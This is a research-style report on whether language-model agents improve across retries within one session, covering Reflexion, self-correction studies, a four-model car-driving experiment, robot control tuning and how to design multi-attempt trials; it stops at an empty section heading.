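# Do language-model agents learn from failed attempts? Measuring changes of strategy within a session

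## What it means for an agent to learn from a failed attempt

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A language-model agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can run a command, query a database or move a motor, see the result and choose its next action. Programmers use agents to write and repair software. Researchers have also used general-purpose models to control games, robots and, in one case, a real car. Agents fail at many of these tasks on the first try. Usually they can try again with the record of the failure still in their input, and sometimes the second or third try succeeds.

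An agent that succeeds after a failed attempt may have learned from the failure, but it may also have gotten lucky, or somebody may have told it something that helped. A list of passes and failures looks the same in all three cases, so we need to know how the agent works to tell them apart.

### The loop of action, observation and retry

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, records its actions and controls what it can read. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop. The harness takes the user's request and calls the model, which produces either a reply or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, adds the call and its result to the record, and calls the model again. The model's context is the text and images it can read during a given call.

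The model retains nothing between calls, so any information it needs about its earlier actions must be in the context or in a file that a tool can load into the context. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the harness puts the earlier messages and tool calls into the prompt for every new turn, so the prompt grows with the conversation. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) it can read and write in a single call. OpenAI notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so a long session can fill the window, and some of the context must then be removed.

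A failure enters the agent's context like everything else. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed commands, describes a harness that appends the failed call and any error the system printed, then asks the model to continue. After a larger failure, such as a robot arm dropping an object or code failing its tests, a person or a program resets the task, and the agent tries again with the failed run still in its context above the new instruction.

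The failed attempt may also be missing from the agent's context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. If such a reset happens between two attempts, the second starts with only what the harness carried over, and even a very capable model cannot learn from the first if the harness kept no record of it.

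In this report, an attempt is one run at a task from its starting state to success or failure. A trial is a series of attempts by one model at one task. A session is one continuous context, which may hold several attempts. Feedback is whatever the agent receives about an attempt, from a bare "failed" to a full error report. The verifier is the test or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

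### Context and weights

In machine learning, "learning" normally means training. A training algorithm compares the model's output with some target or reward, then slightly adjusts the weights, the very large set of numbers that the model's behaviour depends on. These changes persist into every later use of the model. An ordinary session with an agent involves no training, so the model's weights are the same after the third failure as they were before the first.

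Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks its next action, as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. Experience can change what the agent does by changing θ or c. If θ is fixed, anything the agent has learned in a session lies in its context. This is usually called in-context learning, which *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) defines as a fixed-parameter model adapting to evidence it receives while running.

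An agent can use material in its context immediately, without training, but old and new experiences have to share limited space, and every extra page takes more computation. Changed weights take up no room in the context, but they are expensive to produce, and Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others. If an experimenter opens a new session without the old transcript, the agent loses whatever it had learned only in context.

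### A cup, three misses and a success

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm with two tools. One takes a picture, and the other moves the gripper to a position and closes it. The task is to lift a cup. In the first three attempts, the gripper closes on air. After each one, a person puts the cup back in its place and sends the agent a short message. On the fourth attempt, the arm lifts the cup. Did the agent learn from its failed attempts?

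An agent that fails three times and then succeeds may have learned little from its failures. Models commonly pick their actions with some randomness, and cameras and motors add more. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of succeeding, at least one of four attempts would succeed 68% of the time without any learning. If the chance was much higher than that, the model was good from the start and the three failures were bad luck.

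The agent may instead have received a new fact about the task. Suppose the third message mentioned that the cup stands on a raised mat, which the camera angle had hidden, and the agent then aimed higher and lifted the cup. Using this feedback has some value, but the fact came from outside the agent. A fresh agent with the same sentence in its instructions might well have lifted the cup on its first attempt.

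In another version, nobody mentions a mat. The pictures show the gripper closing about three centimetres short every time, so the agent adds three centimetres to the distance. The plan is the same except for one corrected parameter. Learning this kind of correction can be most of the difficulty in control tasks, because the agent doesn't know beforehand how the machine will respond to its commands.

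The remaining possibility is that the agent changes its approach. It had been reaching from the side, where its fingers tip the cup away, and now it reaches from above. This is strategy revision in the proper sense, and it shows in the arm's movement rather than in what the agent writes, because an agent can write "I will grasp from above" and then reach in from the side again. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports something similar in the car experiment. Two of four models improved across attempts, while the other two diagnosed their mistakes accurately but drove much as before.

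Real cases mix these explanations. A new fact can prompt a new approach, and a new approach can work by luck. But the explanations lead to different predictions if the cup is moved to a bare part of the table. A lucky success gives the agent no advantage there, and the fact about the mat no longer applies. The grasp from above should still help, as should the three-centimetre correction if the fault was in the arm's reach. Someone has to watch the arm to tell those two apart. Comparing the share of tasks that agents solve within K attempts in a single session (Seq@K) with the share they solve in K fresh attempts (Pass@K) can help account for luck, but it doesn't distinguish between the fact, the parameter and the approach.

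### During an attempt, between attempts, from task to task

An agent can also correct itself at different moments. It corrects itself during an attempt if it sees in a picture that the gripper is drifting left on its way to a cup and steers it back before closing. It corrects itself between attempts at one task if, after a miss and a reset, it does something different from the start. It learns from one task to the next if, when asked to lift a jug the next day, it allows for the arm's short reach on its first try. Correction between attempts is the main subject here. Evidence about the other two kinds is relevant but doesn't settle whether agents correct themselves between attempts.

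The irrigation system in *Mimir* (2026) illustrates the different kinds of response to failure. Agents propose when and how much to water, and a fast loop repairs individual decisions. A slower loop reviews completed episodes or seasons for recurring problems, such as proposals that keep overreacting to uncertain weather forecasts, and writes brief principles that can inform later proposals. These principles change the context of future decisions, but not the model's weights, the physical model of the field or the safety limits.

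Sometimes the agent learns how it did only when the task is over. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have no access to the right answer while they work. At the end, they receive either a weak signal, comparable to a customer confirming that the problem is solved, or, after a failure, the full sequence of correct actions. This feedback can help them only on later tasks. The correct sequence is also very generous feedback, much closer to the sentence about the mat than to working out a better grasp.

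The best measurements of learning through context concern this kind of transfer. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. With no memory of earlier tasks, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Adding records of its earlier attempts to the context, without changing the weights, raised this to 49.4% under the best policy for choosing which records to keep. Adding reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, raised it only slightly further, to 51.6%.

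The agents mostly carried over knowledge of their surroundings. They looked things up less often, which is consistent with reusing what they had learned about the database or the repository, but they also frequently skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. The experimenters counted only the first round of attempts at each task, before any experience of that task had entered the context, so the 49.4% is little evidence of how well an agent would do when retrying a task it had just failed.

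### Reflexion and the early doubts

The best-known early attempt to make agents learn from failure in this way is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An agent attempted a task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and a language model then read the record and wrote a short reflection on what went wrong. That reflection and at most a few earlier ones went into the context for the next attempt. The weights did not change.

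Shinn and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive attempts. The comparison agent could also reset and retry but wrote no reflections, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. This comparison is sensible because it accounts for the gains from retrying alone. The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. After four attempts at each of 100 shopping requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement, and the researchers stopped the runs.

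In one of Shinn and colleagues' transcripts, the agent's task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt it found a mug and a lamp on desk 1, picked up the mug and went to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There was no lamp there, but the agent tried twice to use one, and the attempt failed. In its reflection the agent blamed the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted in passing that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. Shinn and colleagues present this as a corrected plan. Yet the agent again picked up the mug before turning to the lamp, so the order is very unlikely to have caused the first failure. The note about the lamp's location seems to have helped instead.

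Later the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) published a sceptical reply, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They observed that several reported successes, including Reflexion's on question answering, relied on the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Accuracy can't fall in such a loop, because a right answer ends it and a wrong answer leads to another attempt.

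Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the correct answers as a stopping signal. With the signal, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on a set of school mathematics problems. When it had to judge its own work, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the same problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on a test of common sense. The models could not reliably tell whether their reasoning was right, so they changed correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also compared debate between several copies of a model with a simple majority vote, using the same number of responses for each. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and the majority vote scored 88.2%.

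These papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Huang and colleagues took away all outside information, whereas an agent in a household task can see that the lamp did not switch on. Reflexion's own results are consistent with this. In its experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflection helped GPT-4 only when the model could also run tests. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems with neither reflection nor tests, 52% with reflection alone, 60% with tests alone, and 68% with both.

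The experiments in both papers used older models, though, mainly GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both the success and the failure may not hold for the models of 2026.

### The present dispute

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, thinks the basic problem remains. In a podcast in early 2026 he said that when models fail "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him as saying there isn't "a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" and internal knowledge after failure, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Tworek has a commercial stake in this view. He founded a company, Core Automation, to build models that learn continuously from experience, and was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for it, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace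 how AI learns*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company with a similar aim, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A commercial interest doesn't make any of them wrong, but Tworek was giving an expert's impression without experimental evidence.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the opposite premise, that the ability to learn from natural language in context is the fundamental difference between language-model agents and earlier intelligent systems. They don't claim the ability is dependable, and they document revisions in which the agent ignores the feedback altogether.

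Part of the disagreement is about what "internal knowledge" means. If it means the weights, Tworek is right, because a failure during an ordinary session does not change them. The open question is whether a record of the failure in the context can substitute well enough for a change to the weights. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) falls somewhere in between. It argues that current agents sample from a fixed distribution, and it calls for systems that revise their predictions after an observation and then act on the revision. It treats in-context learning as a possible way to achieve this. It also raises a concern from earlier work that agents discover information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

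If Tworek's description fits current models, an agent with two failures in its context should do no better on its next attempt than a fresh agent at the same task. If learning in context is as central as Yen and colleagues suppose, it should do better, and if it has revised its strategy, the transcript should also show it acting differently. The answer may vary by model and task. For example, the same model could repair a program after one failed test but miss the cup three times in the same way.

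## A worked case: four models given three attempts at driving a car

In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues ran DrivingBench, an experiment that gave four general-purpose models up to three attempts each at driving a real car through a cone course. As in the cup example, each model retried with its failed attempts still in the context. Two models improved. One finished the course on its second attempt, and the other got much further on its third attempt than on its first two. The remaining two models failed at the first turn on all three attempts.

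### The car, the course and the tools

The car was a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a comma four, an add-on computer that sits on the windscreen and can operate the steering, accelerator and brakes through the driving software openpilot. In this experiment, the model chose every steering angle and speed, and openpilot only carried out its commands.

The model drove the car with three tools. The first, observe, returned two camera images, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command. The second, set_motion, took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. The third, stop_now, applied the brakes. The model also had to write about thirty words with every motion command, explaining what it saw and what the command was for, so the transcripts include a stated intention for each movement.

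The car kept moving while the model was thinking. A new command replaced the one in progress, and if no new command came in time, the car braked. If a model takes five seconds to decide while the car moves at one metre per second, the car is five metres past where the picture was taken when the command arrives. For GPT-6 Astra, the median distance travelled between the last picture and the next command was about 4 metres. Letting the car stop first made steering slower, because the steering wheel turned only once the car was rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn from rest, against 1.9 seconds on the move.

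In earlier versions, the models had to submit a whole path for the car to follow, and the harness was meant to compensate for the delay caused by planning. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the harness then rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer near the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues replaced this with a design that shows the model the delay. Each observation includes the age of the image and the measured steering, on the same percentage scale as the command, so the model can compare its command with what the car did. Without those readings, an agent would have struggled to learn how the car responds.

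The course ran for 127 metres through an empty parking lot, with one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends, and ended in a 7-by-5-metre zone of blue cones. Cones marked a corridor 8 metres wide, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, a Chinese news report on the experiment. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake and stopped the car when it left the course or was about to hit something, which is how all ten failed attempts ended. The experimenters estimated that a person could drive the course in well under a minute.

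### What the models were told between attempts

Each trial opened with a long prompt that explained the objective, the tools and some general rules of driving. Based on a calibration run before the trials, the prompt gave about 60 seconds as the time the car would need to turn through 90 degrees at full steering and one metre per second. Judging by the car's turns in the trials, it needed about 25 seconds. All four models therefore started with a figure that was much too high, and they could discover this only by driving the car.

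After a failed attempt, the operator drove the car back to a marked line, straightened the wheels and sent a fixed reflection prompt modelled on Reflexion. In it, the operator told the model that the attempt had ended, likely because of a mistake or a collision, and asked how it had done, why the attempt might have ended and what it could do better. Once the model had answered, the operator sent a second fixed message giving it another attempt. The operator departed from this script only twice, sending "Continue" to Astra after interrupting a turn that had begun too early and "Stop" at the end of Grok's last attempt.

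None of these messages contained a fact about the course or the car, so one explanation from the cup example, in which a person mentions the raised mat, does not apply here. Any specific information a model had on its second attempt came from its own images, steering readings and reflections. All four models drove in every attempt of the final trials.

### The scores

Ramabadran and colleagues measured progress by taking the furthest point along the course's centreline that the car reached while within 4 metres of it, and dividing that distance by the full 127 metres. Each model ran in an agent application at medium reasoning effort.

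| Model | Harness | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay before a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | none needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

One percentage point is about 1.3 metres, and the GPS receiver reported a median accuracy of 0.9 metres. Fable's rise from 9 to 10% is therefore too small to matter, and Grok's three scores differ by at most 4 metres.

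Large jumps in score can also exaggerate how much a model's driving improved. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, within about 15 metres of the start. A long aisle follows that turn, so a model that gets the turn right can add a third of the course to its score. Fable reached 45% by getting through the first turn and driving on to the next hard one, where it failed, so its score doesn't mean that it drove four or five times as well as before.

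### What changed in the driving

Astra's first attempt ended at the right turn out of the long aisle. It had straightened the wheels and commanded a speed of 1.5 metres per second before the car was lined up. When it saw the bend, it commanded full right steering, but there was too little room. In its reflection, Astra wrote that it had "declared the car aligned too early" and that several seconds of thinking at that speed had used up several metres of clearance. It proposed shorter movements at about 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends and islands.

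On its second attempt, Astra set speeds between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second in all its commands, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 on the first. It reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command and stopped the car there itself. It called observe 33 times instead of 13, but the second drive covered twice the distance and took four times as long. Astra therefore observed somewhat more often per metre, about once every 4.1 metres instead of every 5.2, but less often per second.

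The lower speed is the firmer evidence, because Astra announced it, carried it out and had a sensible reason for it. At half the speed, the car travelled half as far during the same five seconds of thought. The car was also moving for less of the time, 65% of the second attempt compared with 85% of the first, because Astra let nearly all its commands run out before sending the next. In the terms of the cup example, the lower speed alone would be a corrected parameter, but together with the short movements and the pauses to look, it is closer to a new approach.

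Fable corrected a different kind of error. A diagonal line of cones crosses the view near the start, and the driver has to work out which side of it the lane is on. Fable chose the wrong side twice. After the second failure, it wrote that the line "was the lane's left edge, not its right edge". It began its third attempt by saying it would keep the line on its left, then sent four commands for full left steering and got through the turn.

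This is a real correction, and Fable made it without help, but it concerns only one line of cones in one parking lot. It would be useless on a course with a different layout, whereas Astra's lower speed should help on almost any course.

Fable also drew a second lesson from the same failure, which may have hurt it. At full steering the car had turned far more than Fable expected, which the misleading figure in the prompt would explain, and Fable decided to use 30% steering by default. It ignored this rule at the first turn. At the right turn where its third attempt ended, it chose exactly 30%, based on an image 20 seconds old, and the car ran out of room. The prompt had told all the models to choose mostly among 30, 60 and 100%, so the number alone doesn't show that Fable was following its own rule. If it was, it had based the rule on an accurate observation about one turn and then applied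 it to a turn that needed more steering.

Grok did act on its first reflection. In its first attempt it had driven straight into the cones, so it resolved to commit to the left turn, and in the second attempt it turned left from the start. But it then waited too long to send its last command, which came 17 seconds after the last image it had seen. In that time the car had rolled 7.4 metres. Grok diagnosed this correctly and wrote that it should "overlap every command", meaning send each one before the previous one ran out. It announced "short overlapping moves" for the third attempt, but the car had already stopped each time it sent a new command.

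Ramabadran and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, which earlier studies had found in games. Grok's plan was probably faulty as well as its execution, because it could not send commands quickly enough to overlap short movements. The median time between its commands in the third attempt was nearly 18 seconds, so a movement had to last longer than that to overlap with the next one. At one metre per second, such a movement would carry the car past the point where all of Grok's attempts ended. Grok could have overlapped long movements at the lowest speed.

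Sol is a clearer example of a model stating a fix and then not acting on it. In its second attempt, it tried to tell the sides of the lane apart by the colours of the cones. Afterwards it called this "the decisive error" and said it would ignore colour and treat the continuous line of cones as the left boundary. The reading of the scene that got Fable through the turn was apparently the same, but Fable then gave four commands to steer left. Sol gave two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as in its first two attempts.

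Even this failure was partly due to the car. From a standstill, the Corolla's controller could build up acceleration and overshoot the requested speed. In Sol's third attempt, the car reached 2.8 metres per second when Sol had asked for 1. At that speed, it covers 15 metres, about the whole distance to the point of failure, in the time Sol typically took to choose a command. Sol's decision to go straight was still wrong, but Sol had very little time to notice and correct it.

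### Luck, a good start and knowledge of the course

Astra's improvement, which looks the most impressive, is hard to interpret because each model had only one trial. If Astra could finish half of its drives from a fresh context, without learning anything, it would still fail once and then succeed in a quarter of trials. The trial also stopped at the first success, so any model that finished would do so on its last attempt, and nobody tested whether Astra could finish again. If the order of attempts made no difference, Fable's best of three would still come last a third of the time.

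Luck explains the driving less well than it explains the scores. A model is unlikely to announce a range of speeds and then keep to it for 24 commands by chance, so Astra very probably changed how it drove because of its first attempt. One success isn't enough to show whether that change is why it finished.

Astra may also have been good from the start. Ramabadran and colleagues' website lets readers rank the models by best attempt or by first attempt, and the order is the same. The size of Astra's initial lead depends on how far from the centreline the scoring allows a car to go. Astra's first drive swung as far as 5.4 metres from the centreline before it recovered. The attempt scored 49% under the 4-metre limit, equivalent to about 62 metres of the course, but would have scored 17%, or about 22 metres, under a 3-metre limit.

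Both figures describe the same path driven by the car. By the first, Astra could already drive half the course and needed only to fix one bad turn. By the second, it was only moderately ahead of Fable's 9%, so its improvement looks far larger. Ramabadran and colleagues report that the ranking is unchanged with bands of 4 to 6 metres, which supports the ranking but does little to establish the size of the gain.

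The safety driver may also have braked too late. The driver was supposed to brake when the car left the course, and if the corridor was 8 metres wide, a car 5.4 metres from its middle was outside it. The experimenters inferred the centreline from the visible cones, and GPS error could account for another metre, so the car may have been nearer the edge than measured. Still, the driver had to judge when each attempt was over, and braking earlier would have prevented Astra from seeing much of what it saw on its first drive.

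Driving over the same ground is easier the second time, so what Astra saw on its first attempt matters. By the end of that attempt, it had been through the first turn and down the long aisle, and had reached the bend where it failed. Grok and Sol had repeatedly seen only the first few metres. The model that gets furthest learns most about the course, so an early lead can grow even if all the models are equally good at revising their strategy.

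However, Astra knew only the first half or so of the course before its successful attempt. It drove the rest, including the last right turn and the final aisle, for the first time on that attempt. Familiarity can explain how it got past the bend that had stopped it, but a general improvement in its driving, or skill it had from the beginning, better explains how it drove the rest.

In their first two attempts, Fable reached 9% and 10% of the course and Grok reached 8% and 11%, so neither had a lead to build on. On the third, Fable got through the turn and Grok didn't. In this respect, Fable's smaller score is better evidence of learning from failure than Astra's finish, although what Fable learned was specific to the course.

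### Differences between the harnesses

The table compares combinations of a model and a harness. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor each add their own instructions and delays, and Ramabadran and colleagues leave separating the effects of model and harness to future work. The harness stayed the same throughout each trial, so it can't easily explain why one model improved between two attempts, but it could explain why Fable improved and Grok did not. For example, Fable's delays were much longer than Grok's, but it let the car stand still while it thought, and in its second attempt the car was moving only 15% of the time.

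Astra and Sol are easier to compare because both ran in Codex, with nearly the same delay before a command. One finished, while the other, a model from OpenAI's previous generation, never left the first turn. This difference probably comes from the models. It also appeared on the first attempt, so it is better evidence of their ability to drive than of their ability to learn.

The token counts on the website let us check roughly whether the harness kept the first attempt in Astra's context. According to Ramabadran and colleagues, Astra used 1.2 million tokens on its first attempt and 6.6 million on its second. Dividing these totals by the number of observations and motion commands gives about 57,000 tokens per call on the first attempt and about 116,000 on the second. We would expect this kind of rise if Codex was still sending the first attempt with each call.

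The experiment's most serious gap is that it has no control with a cleared context. Astra never made a second attempt without the record of its first. The scores therefore measure raw improvement, which includes any gain a fresh agent would have made by trying again.

### Which further runs would help

Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several independent trials per model, which would show how much the scores vary and how often a fresh agent finishes on its first attempt. If Astra finishes about as often on its first attempt as it does after one failure, it learned nothing useful for this course from the failure. If it does clearly better after a failure, more trials of the same kind can't show whether the improvement came from knowing the course or from a better strategy, because every second attempt benefits from both.

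The experimenters could separate them by mirroring the course after the failure, so that left turns become right turns, while keeping the context. Fable's rule about keeping the diagonal line on its left would then send it the wrong way, unless it understood why the rule had worked. Astra's lower speed should help as much as before. A fresh agent would also have to drive the mirrored course for comparison, because the two directions may not be equally hard. With an earlier controller, the Corolla needed about 22.5 metres to reach its full left curve and only 12 to reach its full right one.

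The opposite test keeps the course and removes the failure. A fresh agent could receive a map, or the pictures from the first half of Astra's first drive, without the commands, the crash into the cone line or the reflection. If it drives as well as Astra did on its second attempt, knowing the course was enough to reach that level. Another fresh agent could receive only the advice to stay between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and move in short steps. If it succeeds, the strategy works on a course the agent hasn't seen. Astra's transcript already provides some evidence that an agent can find the strategy alone, which this test wouldn't show.

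Another group should keep the failed attempt in its context but skip the reflection prompt. Every retry in the experiment followed a written reflection, so we can't tell whether the models needed to write down what went wrong or seeing the record would have been enough.

The computing for these runs would be cheap. The four trials together cost $15.40 at list prices, and the eleven attempts took less than 19 minutes in total, each timed from its first command to its last. Most of the expense would be people's time, since somebody has to sit in the car with a foot over the brake during every attempt and drive it back to the line afterwards.

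## Setting up a trial with several attempts

Anyone who lets an agent retry a task has to decide what the agent keeps from one attempt to the next, what feedback it gets about its failure, and how long it may continue. These decisions determine what we can conclude from a later success.

### Resetting the task and the context

The experimenter should reset the task before each attempt. Otherwise, the agent may only finish what it had begun. If a coding agent fixes two of three bugs and then fails the tests, the next attempt is easier because only one bug remains. Restoring the program may not be enough, since the agent can also leave behind notes, stored results or a running process. An experimenter may want to keep a notes file, but the agent can then learn from that file as well as from its context.

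The starting state can be the same for every attempt or vary. A fixed start, like the one Ramabadran and colleagues used, makes the attempts easy to compare but lets an agent improve by remembering the layout. If somebody moves the cup before each attempt, remembering its position doesn't help, so the agent needs a better way to find or grasp it. Some positions are harder than others, though, so varying the start requires more trials.

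Resetting the task leaves the agent's context unchanged. In a clean restart, the experimenter also removes the failed attempt from the context. The driving experiment lacked this control.

### Feedback, history and reflection

Yen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict that the attempt failed, the verifier's own output (such as a failed test), and a critique from a language model. An agent given only the verdict has to find the fault itself, so any improvement is better evidence that it diagnosed the failure. Test output and critiques are closer to what agents get from programmers and users, so trials that use them are better for predicting performance at work. But they can give away part of the answer, as the message about the raised mat did in the cup example. On one benchmark, Yen and colleagues' critics were far more useful when they could read the marking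 scheme. An experimenter can check whether feedback gives away part of the answer by providing the same information to a fresh agent before its first attempt.

The experimenter can also keep the full history of earlier attempts, summarise it or clear it. A full history loses nothing, but rereading it takes more compute with each attempt. If every attempt is equally long and takes one model call, an agent making five attempts rereads ten attempts' worth of history in total. *Feedback That Backfires* found that a recorded failure can also make a small model more likely to repeat it. A summary is shorter, but whoever writes it decides what the agent can learn from. If a summary of the cup attempts mentions three misses but leaves out the gripper's positions, the agent can't work out that it is reaching three centimetres short.

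The wording of a request for reflection can contain a hint. Ramabadran and colleagues asked the models only in general terms what had gone wrong. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had a model rewrite a robot's control program after each failure. The model first had to answer what the main failure was, whether the cause lay in the vision, the control logic or the parameters, and which single change would help most. Several of the faults were in the vision, which the second question had listed as a possible cause. The questions are sensible engineering, but the person who wrote them deserves some of the credit for the diagnosis.

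### Attempts and budgets

More attempts give an agent more chances to learn or get lucky. It also matters whether the agent knows how many it has. Yen and colleagues tell their coding agents which attempt they are on, out of how many, and promise feedback after a failure. An agent that expects another attempt could sensibly use its first to explore, for example by closing the gripper at several heights to see how the arm responds. Its first score would then understate its ability and make its improvement look too large. The notice seems to have had little effect on Yen and colleagues' results, because first-attempt success was about the same when the agents made independent attempts without it.

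Trials often stop at the first success, which saves money but lets one lucky run count as a solution. If the agent wrote a control program, the experimenter can check whether the success was luck by running the program again from other starting positions. An agent that chooses each movement itself, such as a model driving a car, has to repeat the whole task.

The same number of attempts can cost very different amounts. In the driving experiment, Astra used 7.8 million tokens in two attempts, which cost $9.75, while Grok used 1.0 million in three, which cost $0.65. Astra's trial therefore cost as much as fifteen of Grok's. Limiting the number of attempts makes sense when each failure could damage a car or a robot. For software, where a user can buy many attempts from a cheap model, money is often the fairer limit. Tokens measure computation within one model, but their prices differ between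 models. A time limit suits tasks where someone is waiting for the result, though it also penalises models that run on slow servers. Whichever limit the experimenter chooses, recording the other quantities takes almost no extra effort.

### What the agent can revise

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, often many times a second. An agent may revise a single command, a written plan, the controller's parameters or the controller's code, and which of these it revises limits what it can learn.

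Suppose again that the gripper misses the cup. The agent can revise its command to reach three centimetres further, but it has to remember the correction next time. It can revise its plan and decide to grasp from above, but it still has to carry it out, which Sol failed to do in the car. If it changes a parameter for the arm's reach, the controller will apply the correction on every run. But no value of that parameter will make the arm come from above if the controller only allows it to reach from the side.

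Code gives the agent the most flexibility. The agent can add a grasp from above or correct the calculation that locates the cup in the camera image, but it can also break a controller that worked. Once the code is right, the controller runs without the model, so the agent can't stop following a new rule halfway through an attempt.

### Adjusting three parameters

In *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, Van der Merwe and Jha (2025) used a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to adjust three parameters of a robot's movement. In one simulated task, the robot strikes a puck to slide it to a target, and the parameters are the angle, length and duration of the stroke. The model isn't given the puck's size or the friction of the table, so it has to adjust the stroke based on where the puck stops.

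After each attempt, the model received the best parameters so far and the size and direction of the miss. It also received 20 worked examples from a set of about 300, each showing a stroke, its error and the correction needed. For the simulated tasks, the researchers had found the right strokes by brute-force search.

Across 100 versions of the puck task, the best of 20 strokes missed by an average of 1.3 centimetres, compared with 3.7 centimetres when random changes were made to the best stroke so far without a language model. The language-model method had or tied for the lowest average error in four of the five tasks, including one in which a real robot rolled a billiard ball.

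Van der Merwe and Jha also tested the model without the worked examples. They gave it a description of the task and the results of its own earlier attempts, which is much closer to an ordinary series of retries. In three of the four simulated tasks, its average error was larger than that of random changes. In a sample exchange from the paper, the model proposes a stroke that already appears at least twice in its record, each time leaving the puck 65 centimetres from the target.

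The good results therefore depended heavily on worked corrections from similar tasks. These results show that a model can apply such corrections to a new case, but they are weak evidence that it can learn to aim from its own misses. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may do better without the examples.

### Refining a policy from scores and sensor data

Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), in *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, had models write whole control programs and refine them over many rounds. Their main task was CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The maximum score was 500. Because a model could have memorised one of the many existing solutions to CartPole, they changed the numbers that stand for left and right, and in a second version they also rescaled the sensor readings.

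Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into if-then rules and finally into Python code. A program scored the code by averaging its results over 20 runs from varied starting positions. In the next round, the model received its current, previous and best policies with their scores, and the last 20 steps of sensor data from one run. If the code crashed, the model had up to ten chances to repair it, so one round could include several revisions. Each trial lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times for every model and setting.

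| Model | Version 1, first policy | Version 1, best policy | Version 2, first policy | Version 2, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | 344 | 500 | 246 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43 | 425 | 18 | 500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 484 | 71 | 496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 13 | 496 | 19 | 472 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 9 | 430 | 42 | 415 |

The scores are averages over the ten trials, at the randomness setting that worked best for each model. The best of 100 policies can't be worse than the first, and it would usually be better even if the model started afresh every time, so these scores alone aren't strong evidence of learning. In four of its ten trials on version 1, GPT-oss wrote a perfect policy in the first round, so it could not improve in those trials.

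Better evidence comes from a control experiment on another task, in which Carvalho and Nolfi had a smaller GPT-oss model with 20 billion parameters swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Performance fell drastically when they removed all information from the earlier rounds, which comes close to a series of clean restarts. It fell moderately when they removed only the sensor data or only the best policy. Removing the previous policy made no statistically significant difference. The model did better with 20 steps of sensor data than with 5, 50 or 100, so showing it more of a failed attempt didn't always help.

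In one of Qwen's trials on version 2 of CartPole, the first program had rules for the cart's position and speed as well as the pole's angle, but because of their order, only the angle rules ever ran. Qwen rewrote the program to check how fast the pole was turning first, and then its angle. The score rose from 50 to 116, then 297, and reached 500 in the fourth round. Qwen had changed its approach rather than corrected a parameter, and luck is unlikely to explain the improvement because each score is an average of 20 runs.

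Qwen did less well on the pendulum task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. Over 50 rounds, its average score rose from −1,335 for its first policy to −912 for its best, while GPT-oss 120B's rose from −1,725 to −190. Ranking the two models by their first attempts would therefore have given the wrong answer about which could improve more.

### Rewriting a robot's controller after each failure

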